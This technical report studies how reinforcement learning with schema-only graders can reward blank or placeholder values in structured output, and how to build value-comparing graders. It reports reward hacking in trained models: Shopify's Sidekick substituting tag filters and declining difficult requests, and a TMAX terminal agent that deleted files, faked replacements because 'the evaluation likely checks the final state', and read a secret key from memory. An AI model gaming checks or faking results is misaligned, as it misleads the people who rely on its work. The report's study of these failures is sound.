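The original version of GRPO can favour short records even when all valid records earn the same reward. Its loss (the quantity that training minimises) averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers, so it divides each token's contribution by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues point out that this gives tokens in a short successful answer larger updates than tokens in a long one.

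Suppose the true Acme record takes 40 tokens and the blank one 20. Both have an advantage of +0.90, so each token has a weight of about 0.023 in the true record and 0.045 in the blank one. The records are identical up to the opening quotation mark of the vendor's name. The true record then continues with "Acme" and the blank one with a closing quotation mark, which gets twice the weight of "Acme". The difference would be larger if the model reasoned about the invoice before writing the true record and the trainer counted that reasoning as part of the answer.

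When answers fail, the same division favours long ones, because each token gets a smaller penalty. A long record with real values is therefore reinforced less when it passes and discouraged less when it fails. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests that answers get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. A model trained on schema validity often starts with a high success rate, so the shortening effect is more relevant here.

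The effect is probably small. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes it as usually not very significant in GRPO but stronger in GSPO, a later algorithm. The experiments by Liu and colleagues mainly show the other half of the bias. On mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO kept making the model's answers longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, and Dr. GRPO made the incorrect answers much shorter.

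The blank record's tokens get extra weight only under some training settings. Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a reference page for the open-source training library TRL, marks the original length division as not recommended. TRL's default comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that gives every token in a batch equal weight. This default removes the extra weight, but training still favours the blank record because it passes more often.

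### What keeps a model from drifting

The main obstacle to filler is that training can't reinforce it until the model writes some. The invoice run sampled 800 answers. If each had a 0.1% chance of being blank, the run would have a 45% chance of producing no blank records. At 1%, it would produce about eight. A model that reliably copies values from clear invoices may therefore never produce the blanks that would earn full marks.

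Training with a low learning rate for few steps also limits drift. GRPO clips its updates, which limits how much one round can change a token's probability. *DAPO* explains that with the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% is effectively unrestricted. Clipping therefore slows the spread of rare filler but does little to limit filler that is already common.

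Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting version. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the original's. According to Dymetman, training with a very weak penalty would ideally remove the invalid answers and keep the valid ones in their original proportions. If 10% of a model's answers were blank, with the pass rates of 90% and 99% used above, blanks would rise only to 10.9%, and the model would learn to write full records that pass.

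That result assumes that the model can learn to make full records reliable. If it can't, perhaps because one field is too hard, blanks keep their lead of 0.045 in expected reward. The standard formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL then multiplies the odds of a blank record by e^(0.045/β). For a model that starts with 10% blanks, this gives the following shares:

| β | Share of blank records at the optimum |
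|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.02 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.001 | Nearly 100% |

These figures are illustrative and in plain reward units. They don't translate directly into training settings, because GRPO rescales the rewards and training libraries may average the penalty over tokens. But they show how easily a small, persistent reward advantage can outweigh a weak penalty. Mintlify's page lists a penalty coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and a default of 0 in TRL.

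The KL penalty is weak here partly because the starting model already produces blanks. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual form of KL penalises outputs that the starting model rarely produced, but not the loss of other outputs that it did produce. Reversing the direction of the KL measure does not solve the problem. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that even then, with the same starting share and reward lead, blanks would make up at least 90% of answers at any β of 0.005 or less.

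Dymetman's toy experiment shows a related failure in which every valid output has the same reward. A very small model had to produce three-symbol sequences whose first and last symbols matched. It could not remember the first symbol when choosing the last, so it could not learn the general rule. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At 0.1, it put 97% on a single sequence. Repeating one memorised invoice record would be a similar solution, because it satisfies the schema without the model reading anything. Large models are far more capable, and Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

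Many training recipes now omit the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty is meant to keep a model in the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based check of the answer is not limited to such a range. The argument works for a program that compares a mathematical answer with the correct one, but not for a schema-only grader, which is rule-based yet does not check whether the values are correct.

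Even when developers do use the penalty, it does not always work. In *Kevin*, coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 slowed learning, but the model still eventually produced nonsense. The first signs of this appeared within about 50 training steps, so even a short run can change a model's behaviour.

### When the decoder enforces the schema

Constrained decoding removes most of these effects. If the decoder enforces the schema while the model generates its training samples, every completed answer gets a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task.

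Hosted services let users enforce a schema during training. OpenAI's questionnaire example does this, and Microsoft accepts response formats in its training data. A job that enforces the schema this way and also uses a schema-only grader would use computing time for no benefit.

Answers that hit the token limit still earn 0, so the reward then depends only on whether the model finishes in time. This directly favours short values and empty lists. *DAPO* discards groups of answers with identical scores, which would strengthen the effect because the only groups left would be those in which some answers finished and others did not. *DAPO* also tested leaving truncated answers out of the loss, which would remove the effect. In its mathematics experiments, that change raised the score on a competition test from 30 to 36.

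Zero advantages do not correct a model that has already drifted. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee trained a small model to write 20-character summaries, with a reward that fell as the length moved away from 20. The model instead began filling its 256-token limit with random numbers. All eight answers in each group then had the same length and reward, so the advantages became zero and only the KL penalty was still updating the model. The penalty reduced the model's distance from its starting point, but the reward stayed flat for the rest of the run.

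Other terms in the training objective can also matter when rewards barely vary. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied within each group. As the variation fell, the task's contribution to the update shrank, while the contribution from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) stayed the same. They argue that this imbalance leads models to reason in fixed templates that ignore the input.

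An entropy bonus could plausibly do harm here too, though their experiments involved agents that act over several turns, not extraction. With a constant reward, the bonus would encourage more varied values while the decoder kept every record valid. A KL penalty alone would have no such effect at the start of training, because the model has not yet moved from its starting point.

A schema score that never changes is harmless as part of a larger reward. If a grader averages it with a comparison of the values, the schema score adds the same amount to every answer's reward, and subtracting the group mean removes that amount. The advantages then depend only on the comparison of the values.

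## What happened when models were trained on rewards for structure alone?

In published training runs, rewarding structure improved structure, often within a hundred steps. There is much less evidence about whether the values were correct, because most developers measured only what they had rewarded. One small model lost nearly all its accuracy on maths problems. A larger model kept most of its accuracy on several reasoning tests, but its training tasks were of a different kind. The other runs have no separate figure for correctness.

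### The invoice run

When Daily Dose of DS trained Qwen3-8B with the schema-only invoice grader, the number of valid records on the 50 held-out prompts rose from 31 to 41. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without extra training for the task, produced 29. The size of Qwen3-8B's gain is uncertain because there were so few prompts. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain of 20 percentage points runs from about 3 to 37.

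The evaluation applied the same schema check as the training, so these figures don't measure whether the 164 values in the 41 valid records are correct.

The tutorial's sample prompts suggest a harmless explanation for part of the gain, which is that the model may have learned the field names the grader accepted. The prompts contain the instruction to extract "the following fields", but only the invoice text follows. Unless a system prompt supplied the names, the model had to learn by trial that the grader accepted `vendor` and `amount` but not, say, `supplier` and `total`. It could learn the four names without changing how it read an invoice. This might also explain why GPT-4.1 did so badly on an easy task, since it had no chance to learn them.

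Daily Dose of DS also reports that the trained model handles messy inputs better, but gives no figures. The held-out set has only 200 values, so a person could check them against the one-line invoices in an hour or two.

### Training on a benchmark that ignores content

Liquid AI, which develops small language models, released the benchmark *IFStruct* in June 2026. It deliberately leaves out content to measure how well a model follows instructions about form, separately from its ability to write, reason or extract data. The prompts therefore have no source document. One prompt asks for three poetry anthologies for a regional writing contest. Each anthology needs a title, an editor and three or four poems, and each poem needs a title, a poet, a text and a line count between 2 and 40.

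The prompts describe the schema in different ways, including bullet points, tables, annotated examples and JSON Schema itself. A language model rewrote half of them as informal requests, and in some of these the requester changes their mind before settling on a specification. A validator checks each answer's format (JSON or YAML, another text format for data), number of items, keys, types, permitted values and nested lists. Some prompts also forbid commentary or require a code block. An answer passes only if it meets every structural requirement.

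A model can pass a schema check while ignoring the rest of the request. Liquid AI gives the example of a prompt for ten lines of poetry. The validator does not enforce string lengths, so an anthology of untitled, empty poems, each with a line count of 2, should pass.

Blank text may even be safer, because many prompts ask for quotation marks, line breaks or code, which are easy to escape incorrectly.

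Liquid AI used GRPO to train LFM2.5-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on prompts outside the test set. It then ran two other benchmarks. StructEval covers 18 formats and partly scores content, and the Structured Output Benchmark by Singh and colleagues tests extraction from text.

| Model | IFStruct | StructEval | Structured Output Benchmark (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M before training | 21.10 | 43.80 | 56.07 |
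| LFM2.5-350M after training | 44.90 | 45.99 | 68.00 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.50 | 49.45 | 70.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.25 | 72.75 | 81.03 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 95.90 | 80.21 | 85.12 |

The rise of almost 12 points on the Structured Output Benchmark may not reflect better extraction. Liquid AI's figure is a weighted mean of the benchmark's metrics, some of which measure structure and others values. Even the value accuracy metric depends on structure, because every value in an invalid answer counts as wrong.

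Suppose that 70% of the values in valid records are correct both before and after training, while the share of records that are valid rises from 75% to 92%. Value accuracy then rises from 52.5% to 64.4%, although the model is no better at extracting correct values. Even if the 70% had fallen to 65%, value accuracy would have risen to 59.8%.

A model that left every field blank would lose the value part of the score, so the result is evidence against filler in every field, but it does not rule out filler in some. Readers could check for that only if Liquid AI published the accuracy of the values in valid records before and after training.

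Comparison with the other models in the table shows that the two skills can be only weakly connected. After training, LFM2.5-350M scored almost 9 points higher than Qwen3.5-4B on IFStruct but 13 points lower on the Structured Output Benchmark. It also still scored slightly lower than Qwen3.5-0.8B on the Structured Output Benchmark, even though its IFStruct score was nearly three times as high.

Liquid AI advises anyone training a model against IFStruct to add a quality signal to the reward, such as a model judge, because the benchmark has none. Liquid AI does not say whether its own training run included one.

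In *Fine-tuning a 350M Model for Better Structured Outputs in 100 GRPO Steps*, Monigatti, burtenshaw and Paniego repeated the exercise for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They used about 500 training samples and a free GPU, and updated only about 6 million added parameters. They rewarded the model for valid formatting, the right number of fields and compliance with a JSON Schema.

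After 100 steps, the IFStruct pass rate had risen from 22.6% to 29.7%. The pass rate for JSON prompts rose from 18.0% to 31.9%, while the rate for YAML hardly changed, so the gain was largely limited to what the reward measured. These results also concern structure alone. They are not fully independent of Liquid AI's, because Monigatti contributed to the IFStruct post.

### Schema Reinforcement Learning

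In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) did test whether answers were right after training, though on different tasks. They collected about 40,000 schemas from GitHub and a public schema store. Many are far more complex than the invoice schema, with an average nesting depth of about 17 levels. The model is given a schema and can write any JSON record that satisfies it, so most fields have no correct value.

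The reward is not purely structural, because it also checks the values in some fields. In a quarter of the training tasks, the model must copy a given string of awkward characters into a named field, and the validator checks that the string is intact. This copying trains a skill that extraction needs. Other tasks contain special instructions, such as encoding the words "penguin dog cat" in base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits), which Lu and colleagues enforce by adding `const` or `pattern` to the schema.

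A pass-or-fail reward would give the model little guidance on such complex schemas, because one misplaced bracket makes the whole answer fail. Lu and colleagues instead built a validator that returns the share of an answer's tokens that are correct under the schema. If the JSON breaks partway, the validator splits the text at the error, pads the gap and scores what remains.

A learned reward model also scores each answer, and training updates it alongside the main model. For each of the two scores, Lu and colleagues subtract the average for the other answers to the same prompt, then add the results. They adapted this from a method called PRIME, which trains the reward model on a verifier's verdicts. The learned reward therefore probably contains little independent information about whether values are right.

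The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. SchemaBench is the held-out part of the schema collection. In the other four tests, the model had to put its answer in a JSON record, and Lu and colleagues checked whether the answer was correct.

| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchemaBench | 36.45% | 60.59% | 79.67% |
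| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.91% | 89.46% | 90.90% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 85.60% | 63.80% | 88.00% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 71.83% | 66.97% | 70.74% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 84.98% | 84.56% | 84.81% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the schema score. It lowered the GSM8K score by five points and the MMLU score by about one, and left ARC-Challenge almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores more on all four reasoning tests and improved the schema score less. A smaller model, LLaMA-3.2 3B, improved on both maths tests but lost more than four points on MMLU.

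These scores are ambiguous in some of the same ways as Liquid AI's. Lu and colleagues attribute some improvements to fewer parsing errors, so gains in validity may hide losses in reasoning. The maths figures also look odd, because an 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.60% on MATH-500 before training, while GPT-4o scored 41.40%. Small changes in these columns therefore deserve little weight.

A more serious limit is that the reinforcement learning did not include the reasoning tests. Their results indicate that training mostly preserved skills outside the rewarded task, but they do not show how it affected the contents of the records that earned the rewards.

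In a shorter experiment closer to schema-only grading, Lu and colleagues trained the 3B model on 10,000 samples with an ordinary outcome check instead of the finer validator. Its schema score rose only from 28.51% to 31.15%, while MATH-500 rose from 35.40% to 39.40% and ARC-Challenge fell from 79.27% to 78.92%. Because the reward barely changed the behaviour it targeted, it was unlikely to do much damage elsewhere, so this run is only weak evidence that such rewards are safe.

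The best evidence that the trained models could still choose useful values is their performance on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. To pass, a model must usually pick the right function and give it the right arguments. The 8B model's overall score rose from 24.08% to 70.10%, compared with 52.69% after supervised fine-tuning. Much of that rise probably came from making calls in the required form, because the untrained model scored only 0.39% on the simplest category. But the trained model scored 72.09% on that category, which it could not have done by filling its arguments with blanks.

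The 3B model's results were less clear. Its overall score rose from 35.72% to 57.00%, compared with 64.10% after supervised fine-tuning. Its score on requests that no available function could serve fell from 73.26% to 45.03%, because it more often made a call when it should have made none. This error resembles filling in a date that the invoice does not contain. However, the untrained model could rarely make a proper call, so its high starting score may not reflect good judgement.

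### A format reward that destroyed maths accuracy

The clearest collapse came from a small 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters. A researcher trained it with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems. The prompt told the model to solve each problem step by step and put the final answer in answer tags. The tags are a simple structure that, like JSON, a program can check without knowing the answer.

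The researcher trained the model three times from the same starting point. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded only the right answer, and the third rewarded both, with weights of 0.7 on the answer and 0.3 on the tags. In all three runs, the researcher measured accuracy separately by comparing the last number in the response with the correct answer.

| What the reward measured | Format compliance | Accuracy |
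|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Right answer only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the tags-only reward, the model ended up following the format every time and getting almost every problem wrong. Judged by reward alone, the run looked perfect. Within just 20 steps, format compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. Both then changed little, because almost every answer already earned the full reward.

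In the run that rewarded only the right answer, accuracy improved, but the model nearly stopped using the tags. As with the structure-only reward, the quality that the reward ignored got worse, even though nothing in the reward penalised it.

This is a single experiment with one random seed and 50 test problems, but the fall in accuracy is much too large to be sampling noise. The starting figures differ slightly because the tags-only run used different GPUs. Taking the last number in each response as the final answer seems sound. When the researcher compared this method with a model judge's reading of 500 responses, the two agreed in most cases, with an F1 score of 0.938.

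The accuracy figures come from randomly sampled answers, though. On the same measure, the untrained model scored 0.265 when sampled and about 0.44 when it always chose the most likely token. The researcher compared the two methods only for the untrained model and for models trained on accuracy, so it is unclear how much training on tags alone lowered accuracy without random sampling.

### Why accuracy collapsed there and not elsewhere

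The tags-only run may be less unusual than it looks. The invoice run could have lost accuracy without anyone noticing, and the IFStruct runs could have lost content. Among the runs with a mainly structural reward, only Schema Reinforcement Learning has evidence that training largely preserved correctness, and that evidence comes from other tasks. Still, several differences could explain why the small maths model did so badly.

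The most likely cause is that the reward gave no credit for the steps a small model writes out to solve a word problem. A quick guess in tags received full marks, just as a correct solution did. Writing out the steps also put the reward at risk, because responses were limited to 512 tokens and some of the model's attempts were cut off before they reached an answer. A solution cut off before the tags were written received nothing.

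The drop was about as large as the one in Ray's arithmetic puzzles when an enforced schema left no room for intermediate steps. This suggests the model had stopped working through the problems, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

Most invoice fields need much less work than the maths problems. The vendor's name is in the prompt, and copying it takes only a few tokens. Fields that require calculation are closer to those problems. If an invoice gives 12 line items but no total, or a payment term instead of a due date, the model has to work out the value, and a schema-only grader gives the same reward for a guess as for the correct answer.

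The small model's starting accuracy probably mattered too. Fewer than one in four of its answers were right, so a reward that treated right and wrong answers alike reinforced mostly wrong ones.

This fits the link Baronio and colleagues draw between reward hacking and tasks beyond a model's ability. On harder tasks, even their stronger model rewrote only the simple operations and left the ones that took the most compute to the existing library. An extraction model could similarly read the easy fields and fill the rest with placeholders.

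The details of the format rule can also make a training run unstable. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, reports that simple format rewards added to the main reward often work best, while rules that restrict the model too much can speed up collapse. One such rule required fewer than 70 characters after the final answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish. It caused an early collapse and a large loss of accuracy.

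Some structural rewards may do little harm only because the model cannot earn them. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) trained models of several sizes to answer questions in fixed templates. After GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter models followed almost all of the templates almost perfectly, yet their performance still differed in ways that format could not explain. A half-billion-parameter model followed one of the harder templates 0.00% of the time, probably because it had never produced an example for training to reinforce.

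Even a short run can damage a model. The tags-only model lost most of its accuracy within 20 steps, and the other runs were longer, at about 200 steps for the invoice run and 100 for the Hugging Face run. Damage can also build up slowly. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### What a small reward for content can do

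The combined maths run suggests that a model can learn structure and correctness together. Its accuracy ended at 0.325, almost the same as in the run that rewarded only correct answers, and its format compliance more than doubled. The researcher had expected the easier format reward to crowd out the reward for correct answers.

The weights help explain why that did not happen. A wrong answer in tags earned 0.3, a right answer without tags earned 0.7, and a right answer in tags earned 1, so solving the problem earned more than guessing, even without tags. But the experiment was not repeated with different weights, so it cannot show how small the content reward could be and still prevent this.

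In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) gave content much less weight than structure. They trained Qwen3-4B for 250 training steps to write recipes as JSON, with ingredients, steps and nutritional information. Of the 2.9 points an answer could earn, up to 2.4 came from valid JSON, the required keys and a properly marked code block. The other 0.5 depended on how closely the content matched a reference recipe, so a record with no correct content could earn 83% of the maximum.

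The trained model reached 89.7% structural accuracy, compared with 65.4% for the same base model after supervised fine-tuning. The content part of the reward also rose, but only after the reward for valid JSON levelled off. Hu and Wu call this an "emergent curriculum", in which the model learns syntax before meaning.

GRPO can teach structure first and then content without any schedule. While some answers in a group are invalid, the large structural terms dominate the comparison. Once almost every answer is valid, those terms cancel out, and the content term determines which answers the model learns from, even if its weight is small.

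The "hallucination rate" in *RL-Struct* is the percentage of invented keys. The name is misleading for readers interested in filler, because a recipe with made-up ingredients under the right keys would not count. Hu and Wu measured content separately, using word overlap with the reference and a score from GPT-4-Turbo.

### Stand-ins in trained systems

Two accounts from larger projects describe models that substituted something acceptable for what the user wanted. Neither project rewarded structure alone, so the accounts illustrate what such substitutions can look like but can't be used to estimate how often schema-only grading produces them.

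Shopify's *Building production-ready agentic systems* (2025) describes training for Sidekick, an assistant that helps merchants run their online shops. Its tasks include turning requests into database filters. Shopify trained the model with GRPO and a staged reward that combined syntax and schema checks with evaluations from model judges.

When a merchant wanted to select customers with enabled accounts, the model learned to write `customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'` instead of the correct filter, `customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`. The two look similar and both are well formed, but tags are free-text labels unrelated to account status, so the model's filter would find only customers who happened to have a matching label.

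Shopify calls this "tag hacking" because the model used customer tags as a catch-all instead of finding the proper field. A likely reason is that tags can hold any text, whereas the status field accepts only certain values. The model also sometimes wrote values that a field did not permit, which the validator could reject. Putting the condition in a tag would avoid that risk.

Sidekick also learned to explain why it could not help instead of attempting difficult requests, which is similar to returning a blank record. Shopify gives no rates for either behaviour. In response, it updated both the validators and the judges. The accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation from 0.66 to 0.75. With those changes, the quality of whole conversations matched Shopify's supervised fine-tuning baseline.

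In the other case, described in *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models to complete tasks by typing commands in a terminal. In one test, their 9-billion-parameter model had to process a set of financial documents and produce a table of invoice data. It accidentally deleted the documents, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand.

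The model wrote in its reasoning that the files were gone, that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state", and that it would create that state manually, so this was not a simple misreading. It also wrote that it had the right amounts from its earlier analysis, so the table may not have been entirely invented. The attempt scored 0, which means the benchmark's check caught the problem.

Ivison and colleagues found this in a light manual check that turned up two clear cases of reward hacking. In the other case, the model solved a code-breaking task by reading the secret key from the program's memory, and described its solution as cheating before submitting it. The researchers leave the connection between these cases and their training to future work.

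Ivison and colleagues' project also provides a rare estimate of how often automatically written graders are too weak. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, review their 14,601 generated training tasks. It judged that 76.4% had checks a model could pass without fully completing the task, and it found no problem in only 7.7%. The team repaired most of the weak checks and dropped the tasks they could not fix. These were a model's judgements, and the tasks involved terminals rather than JSON records, but the result suggests that it is easy to write a weak check and think it adequate.

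### Nobody seems to have counted the blanks

No one seems to have tracked the share of blank, default or placeholder values in a published run of schema-only training. Measuring it would be the most direct test of the prediction that such training favours filler, and it would be easy. For a free-text field, a short script could count empty strings and common placeholders at each training step.

A few projects have measured something close to this. *Chart-RVR* (2025) trained models to explain charts and rebuild the tables behind them. Its reward included 0.5 for output that parsed as JSON, another 0.5 if the keys "columns" and "rows" appeared, and a further reward for reconstructing the table. The paper reports that models suddenly collapsed early in training and never recovered, but the cause was a reward for longer reasoning, not the JSON rewards. The fix included a score of zero for responses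 with more than five line breaks in a row. This shows that models can pad their output when they are rewarded for length, but the paper doesn't count empty fields.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closest to measuring a fill rate. It trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO, tested it on 320 held-out questions, and separately recorded how often the model answered in the required format and how often those answers were right.

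| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of the questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy came from missing answers, so it is not good evidence that the model had forgotten the law. The 65.7% accuracy among the answers it gave is uncertain because it rests on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. It is also unclear whether the model stopped giving answers or ran out of room before reaching them.

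This model lost the required format, whereas schema-only training would preserve the format but might leave fields empty. It would still help for a developer to record separately, for each field, how often the model writes a value and how often those values are right. If an invoice model's value accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, these two figures would show whether it had started leaving dates blank or writing wrong ones.

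## How should a grader compare field values with reference answers?

A blank record stops earning full marks once the grader knows what the invoice says. The developer stores a reference answer in the dataset row for each prompt, and the grader compares the model's record with it. For the four-field invoice task, the grader can still be short:

```python
def grade(answer, row):
    try:
        record = json.loads(answer)
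    except ValueError:
        return 0.0                      # does not parse
    if not validator.is_valid(record):
        return 0.0                      # breaks the schema
    ref = row["reference"]
    hits = [
        clean_name(record["vendor"]) == clean_name(ref["vendor"]),
        parse_date(record["date"]) == parse_date(ref["date"]),
        abs(record["amount"] - ref["amount"]) < 0.005,
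        record["currency"] == ref["currency"],
    ]
    return sum(hits) / len(hits)
```

Here `clean_name` removes differences in case and spacing, and `parse_date` converts a string to a calendar date, or returns nothing if it can't. The true Acme record scores 1, a record with one wrong value scores 0.75, and the blank record scores 0. Larger schemas also require deciding which fields to pair up, how much variation to allow, and how to handle answers that violate the schema.

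### Flattening records into fields

Most real records are nested. Singh and colleagues handle this by flattening both the model's record and the reference answer into a list of paths, each leading to a single value. The price of the first line item, for instance, has the path `items.0.price`. If G is the set of paths in the reference answer, g(p) is the reference value at path p, and r(p) is the model's value there, then:

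value accuracy = |{p ∈ G : r(p) = g(p)}| / |G|

A path the model leaves out counts as wrong. An answer that fails to parse or breaks the schema scores zero, however many of its values are right.

The formula divides by the number of reference paths, so on its own it would not penalise extra fields. Singh and colleagues therefore measure the overlap between the two sets of paths with an F1 score, which falls when paths are missing or extra. On text records, an overlap below 0.95 sets value accuracy to zero. This is very strict. If an invoice has ten line items with two fields each and the model omits the last item, the overlap is 0.947 and the score is zero. On image and audio records, they multiply the score by (F1/0.90)², capped at 1, which would leave this record's score unchanged. The softer rule is better suited to a training reward, because the reward rises gradually as a record improves.

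Counting every path equally can also give the important fields almost no weight in the score. An invoice with four header fields and 40 line items of three fields each has 124 paths, so the vendor, date, total and currency together make up about 3% of the score. A model could fill all four with placeholders and lose only that 3%. Developers can avoid this by scoring the header and the line items separately and averaging the two scores.

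### Normalising and comparing by type

Exact comparison would mark "ACME Corp." wrong when the reference is "Acme Corp". To prevent this, the grader normalises both values with the same function before comparing them. The function might convert text to lower case, trim spaces, parse dates and look up known aliases, such as "Acme Corporation".

Normalising can erase differences that matter. A rule that strips all punctuation turns "12.50" into "1250", which then matches an amount a hundred times larger. Converting to lower case is harmless for company names but can make two different product codes match. If the grader accepts "15 March 2024" as a match for 2024-03-15, the comparison rewards both forms equally, so the schema has to require the second form if the accounting system needs it.

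The right comparison depends on the field:

| Field | Comparison | Near miss that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Equal after normalising and alias lookup | "Apex Corp" for "Acme Corp" |
| Date | Same calendar date | 2024-03-16 for 2024-03-15 |
| Amount | Equal to the nearest cent | 1,205.00 for 1,250.00 |
| Currency | Same three-letter code | CAD for USD |
| Email or account number | Same characters | One digit changed |
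| Free-text description | Word overlap or a model judge | The same words with "not" added |

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple for extracting JSON from images, sets the comparison method separately for each field of each reference answer. A language model labels the field "exact", "fuzzy" or "ignore". A value in a fuzzy field earns full credit if it differs from the reference only slightly in spelling or, for numbers, by a small relative error. This makes sense for a figure estimated from a line on a chart, but not for an invoice total, where a tolerance of 1% would accept 1,240 dollars for 1,250.

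The "ignore" label covers optional fields unrelated to the user's request. It keeps the grader from penalizing the model for details the user didn't ask about, but the grader checks only the form of these fields, so it doesn't penalize filler either.

For longer text, Singh and colleagues use a second measure, which they call faithfulness. They convert both values to lower case, remove punctuation and articles, split them into words (tokens) and calculate:

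F1(p) = 2 × (tokens in common) / (tokens in g(p) + tokens in r(p))

Faithfulness is the average of F1(p) over all reference paths. Missing paths count as zero, and so do all paths of an invalid answer.

Word overlap gives credit for partly correct wording, but it counts important and unimportant words equally. In one of their examples, the reference has "December 1st" and the model wrote "First of December". They share only the token "december", so this correct answer scores 2 × 1/(2 + 3) = 0.40. In the meeting record where a model changed "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", the wrong answer scores 2 × 2/(4 + 3) = 0.57. Training on this score would reward the false age range more than the true date, so word overlap is a poor choice for dates, numbers and anything else that a program can parse.

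### Matching items in lists

Paths such as `items.0.price` include each item's position, so items have to be in the right positions to score well. Suppose an invoice lists a cable, a desk and a lamp, each with a name and a price, and the model returns only the desk and the lamp. The grader compares the model's desk with the reference cable, and the model's lamp with the reference desk. All six reference values count as wrong, although the model got four of them right.

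Singh and colleagues chose this rule deliberately, because position is part of the answer for speaker turns or a timeline of events. They also apply it to the line items of a receipt, where a missing line has the same effect as in the example. They acknowledge that the rule is too harsh on lists whose order doesn't matter, and suggest marking in future which lists have a meaningful order.

For an unordered list, the grader can first pair up the items by scoring every possible pair, such as the model's desk against each reference item, and keeping the set of pairs with the highest total. In the example, the model gets credit for four of the six values. If items have a unique identifier, such as a product code, pairing by identifier is simpler and easier to debug.

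Two rules keep such a grader from rewarding padding. It should match each reference item only once, because otherwise a model could copy one correct line item 40 times and get credit for every copy. It should also divide by the length of the longer list, so that surplus items lower the score. Otherwise, a model could list every number on the page and rely on the pairing step to pick out the right ones.

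### Combining structure and values

The grader has to combine the validity result and the value score into one reward. An additive reward adds points for structure to points for values. A gate gives no points for structure but sets the reward to zero if the structure is wrong.

Feng and colleagues use a compromise between the two. An answer that is not valid JSON earns −0.1. Any other answer earns the square of the share of reference fields it matches, multiplied by 0.8 if the record does not satisfy the schema. The table applies the three methods to the Acme invoice. The additive version gives half its points for a valid record and half for value accuracy. All three methods count the amount written as a string as a mismatch.

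| Answer | Additive | Gate | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right values, but the amount is a string | 0.375 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Valid record with two of four values right | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blank record | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unparseable text | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The blank record earns nothing under the gate, but under the additive reward it gets full credit for structure and scores higher than a record whose only error is a pair of quotation marks.

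The usual objection to a strict gate is that a weak model learns nothing from it. If only 5% of a model's answers satisfy the schema, 81% of groups of four contain no valid answer. Every reward in such a group is zero, so the group has no effect on training. OpenAI also advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp". *SO-Bench*'s reward avoids the problem because a record that breaks the schema can still earn up to 0.8 for its values.

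The softer penalty has a less obvious advantage in fields the model finds hard. Suppose the model always gets three of four fields right. The fourth is an account number, and any failed attempt at it breaks the schema. The model can either attempt the real number or write an invented one that fits the pattern. An invented number keeps the record valid with three of four values right, which earns 0.75 under the gate. The real attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so inventing is the better choice unless attempts succeed more than 75% of the time. The break-even point depends on the reward:

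| Reward | Success rate above which an honest attempt earns more |
|---|---|
| Schema-only grader | Never |
| Additive, half for structure | 80% |
| Gate | 75% |
| Feng and colleagues | 20% |

A strict gate removes the reward for a wholly blank record but still encourages filler in single fields, because one malformed value loses the model all credit for the fields it got right. If the decoder enforces the schema during training, attempts can no longer break it, so an invented value has no advantage over a wrong attempt and the gate does no harm.

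Squaring the match score also helps because it reduces the reward for lucky matches. A model that returns the same record for every invoice will sometimes get the currency right. One matching field out of four scores 0.25 without squaring and about 0.06 with it.

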